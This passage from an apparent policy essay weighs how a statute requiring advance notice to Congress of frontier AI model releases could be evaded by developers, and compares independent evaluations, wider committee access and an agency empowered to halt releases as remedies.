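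| Send a thin notice | The justification for the 2025 sale to Kuwait | List the tests that went well |
| Choose a bad moment | The planned missile sale to Jordan in 1975 | Send the notice in late July, just before the recess |
| Keep silent | The secret sales to Iran | Use the model inside the company and never release it |

Careful drafting can deal with several of these problems. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used for later training as well as the original run, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by stopping just short of it and finishing the training under another name. A longer waiting period in summer, like the 60 days in the later chip bills, would defeat the July tactic if the law also extended the period for passing a resolution to match.

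Secret contracts are the most difficult case. The statute could require the company to notify the intelligence committees, but the president could classify the project and order the company to say nothing. That would again set Congress against the president, and the company would probably obey the executive branch, its customer. Congress would do better to require notice from the agency that buys the model, as Ashley Deeks's proposed framework would for high-risk uses.

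### Three remedies compared

Congress could fix different weaknesses in the statute by requiring technical assessments with notices, giving full committees automatic access after a set time, or letting an agency halt a release.

**Technical assessments.** An independent assessment would be the most effective remedy for notices that contain too little information. The FRONTIER Act would already require the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators, who would report at least every six months. The evaluators would send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes first. The hypothetical statute could require an update on the new model with each notice, and require that the update also go to the committees.

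Much would depend on who chose and paid the evaluators. Bullock warns that if companies pay auditors without firm rules, auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company also announced a plan to place outside evaluators in its offices, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The statute should require this access, because a company can withdraw a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient.

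AI notices could follow the 2010 rule on opening Gang of Eight findings to the full intelligence committees, but that rule's 180 days would be far too long because a company might have released two more models by then. If only the chairs received the confidential part of a notice, every member of the four committees should automatically be able to read it within about a week, leaving three weeks to act.

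Sending the notice to more legislators is the least burdensome remedy and the easiest to draft, and it would stop a company from keeping the matter quiet by briefing only two or three friendly members. But it would only add readers, who wouldn't learn much if the notice contained little useful information.

**An agency that can halt a release** would address the timing problem, because it could act in a day, while Congress might need two months. It could also follow written criteria, hear the company's side and defend its decision in court, which would answer much of the free speech and bill of attainder objections to a resolution about one model.

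The president would control the agency, so it might ignore a dangerous model from a company friendly to the administration or pursue a harmless one from an unfriendly company. Anthropic sets out several safeguards against this. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a remedy, or it might be allowed to act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. In an emergency, its order could take effect at once and lapse unless a court upheld it in time.

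People still disagree about how dangerous a model must be before the government can block it. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Shakeel Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). Anthropic said it would revise the bill after other safety advocates objected, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

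The law can reasonably require that danger be imminent before officials intervene with a model that its developer can switch off, because they can wait for evidence and still act. With published weights, the harm may come months after the last chance to prevent it, so the agency should be able to delay publication on evidence of a serious risk, even a distant one.

If Congress adopted only one of the three, the agency would do the most to stop a dangerous release. But it would also leave Congress more dependent on the executive than the hypothetical statute was meant to, unless the committees received the same notice and assessment as the agency on the same day. The committees could then question officials who had not acted while there was still time to stop the release.
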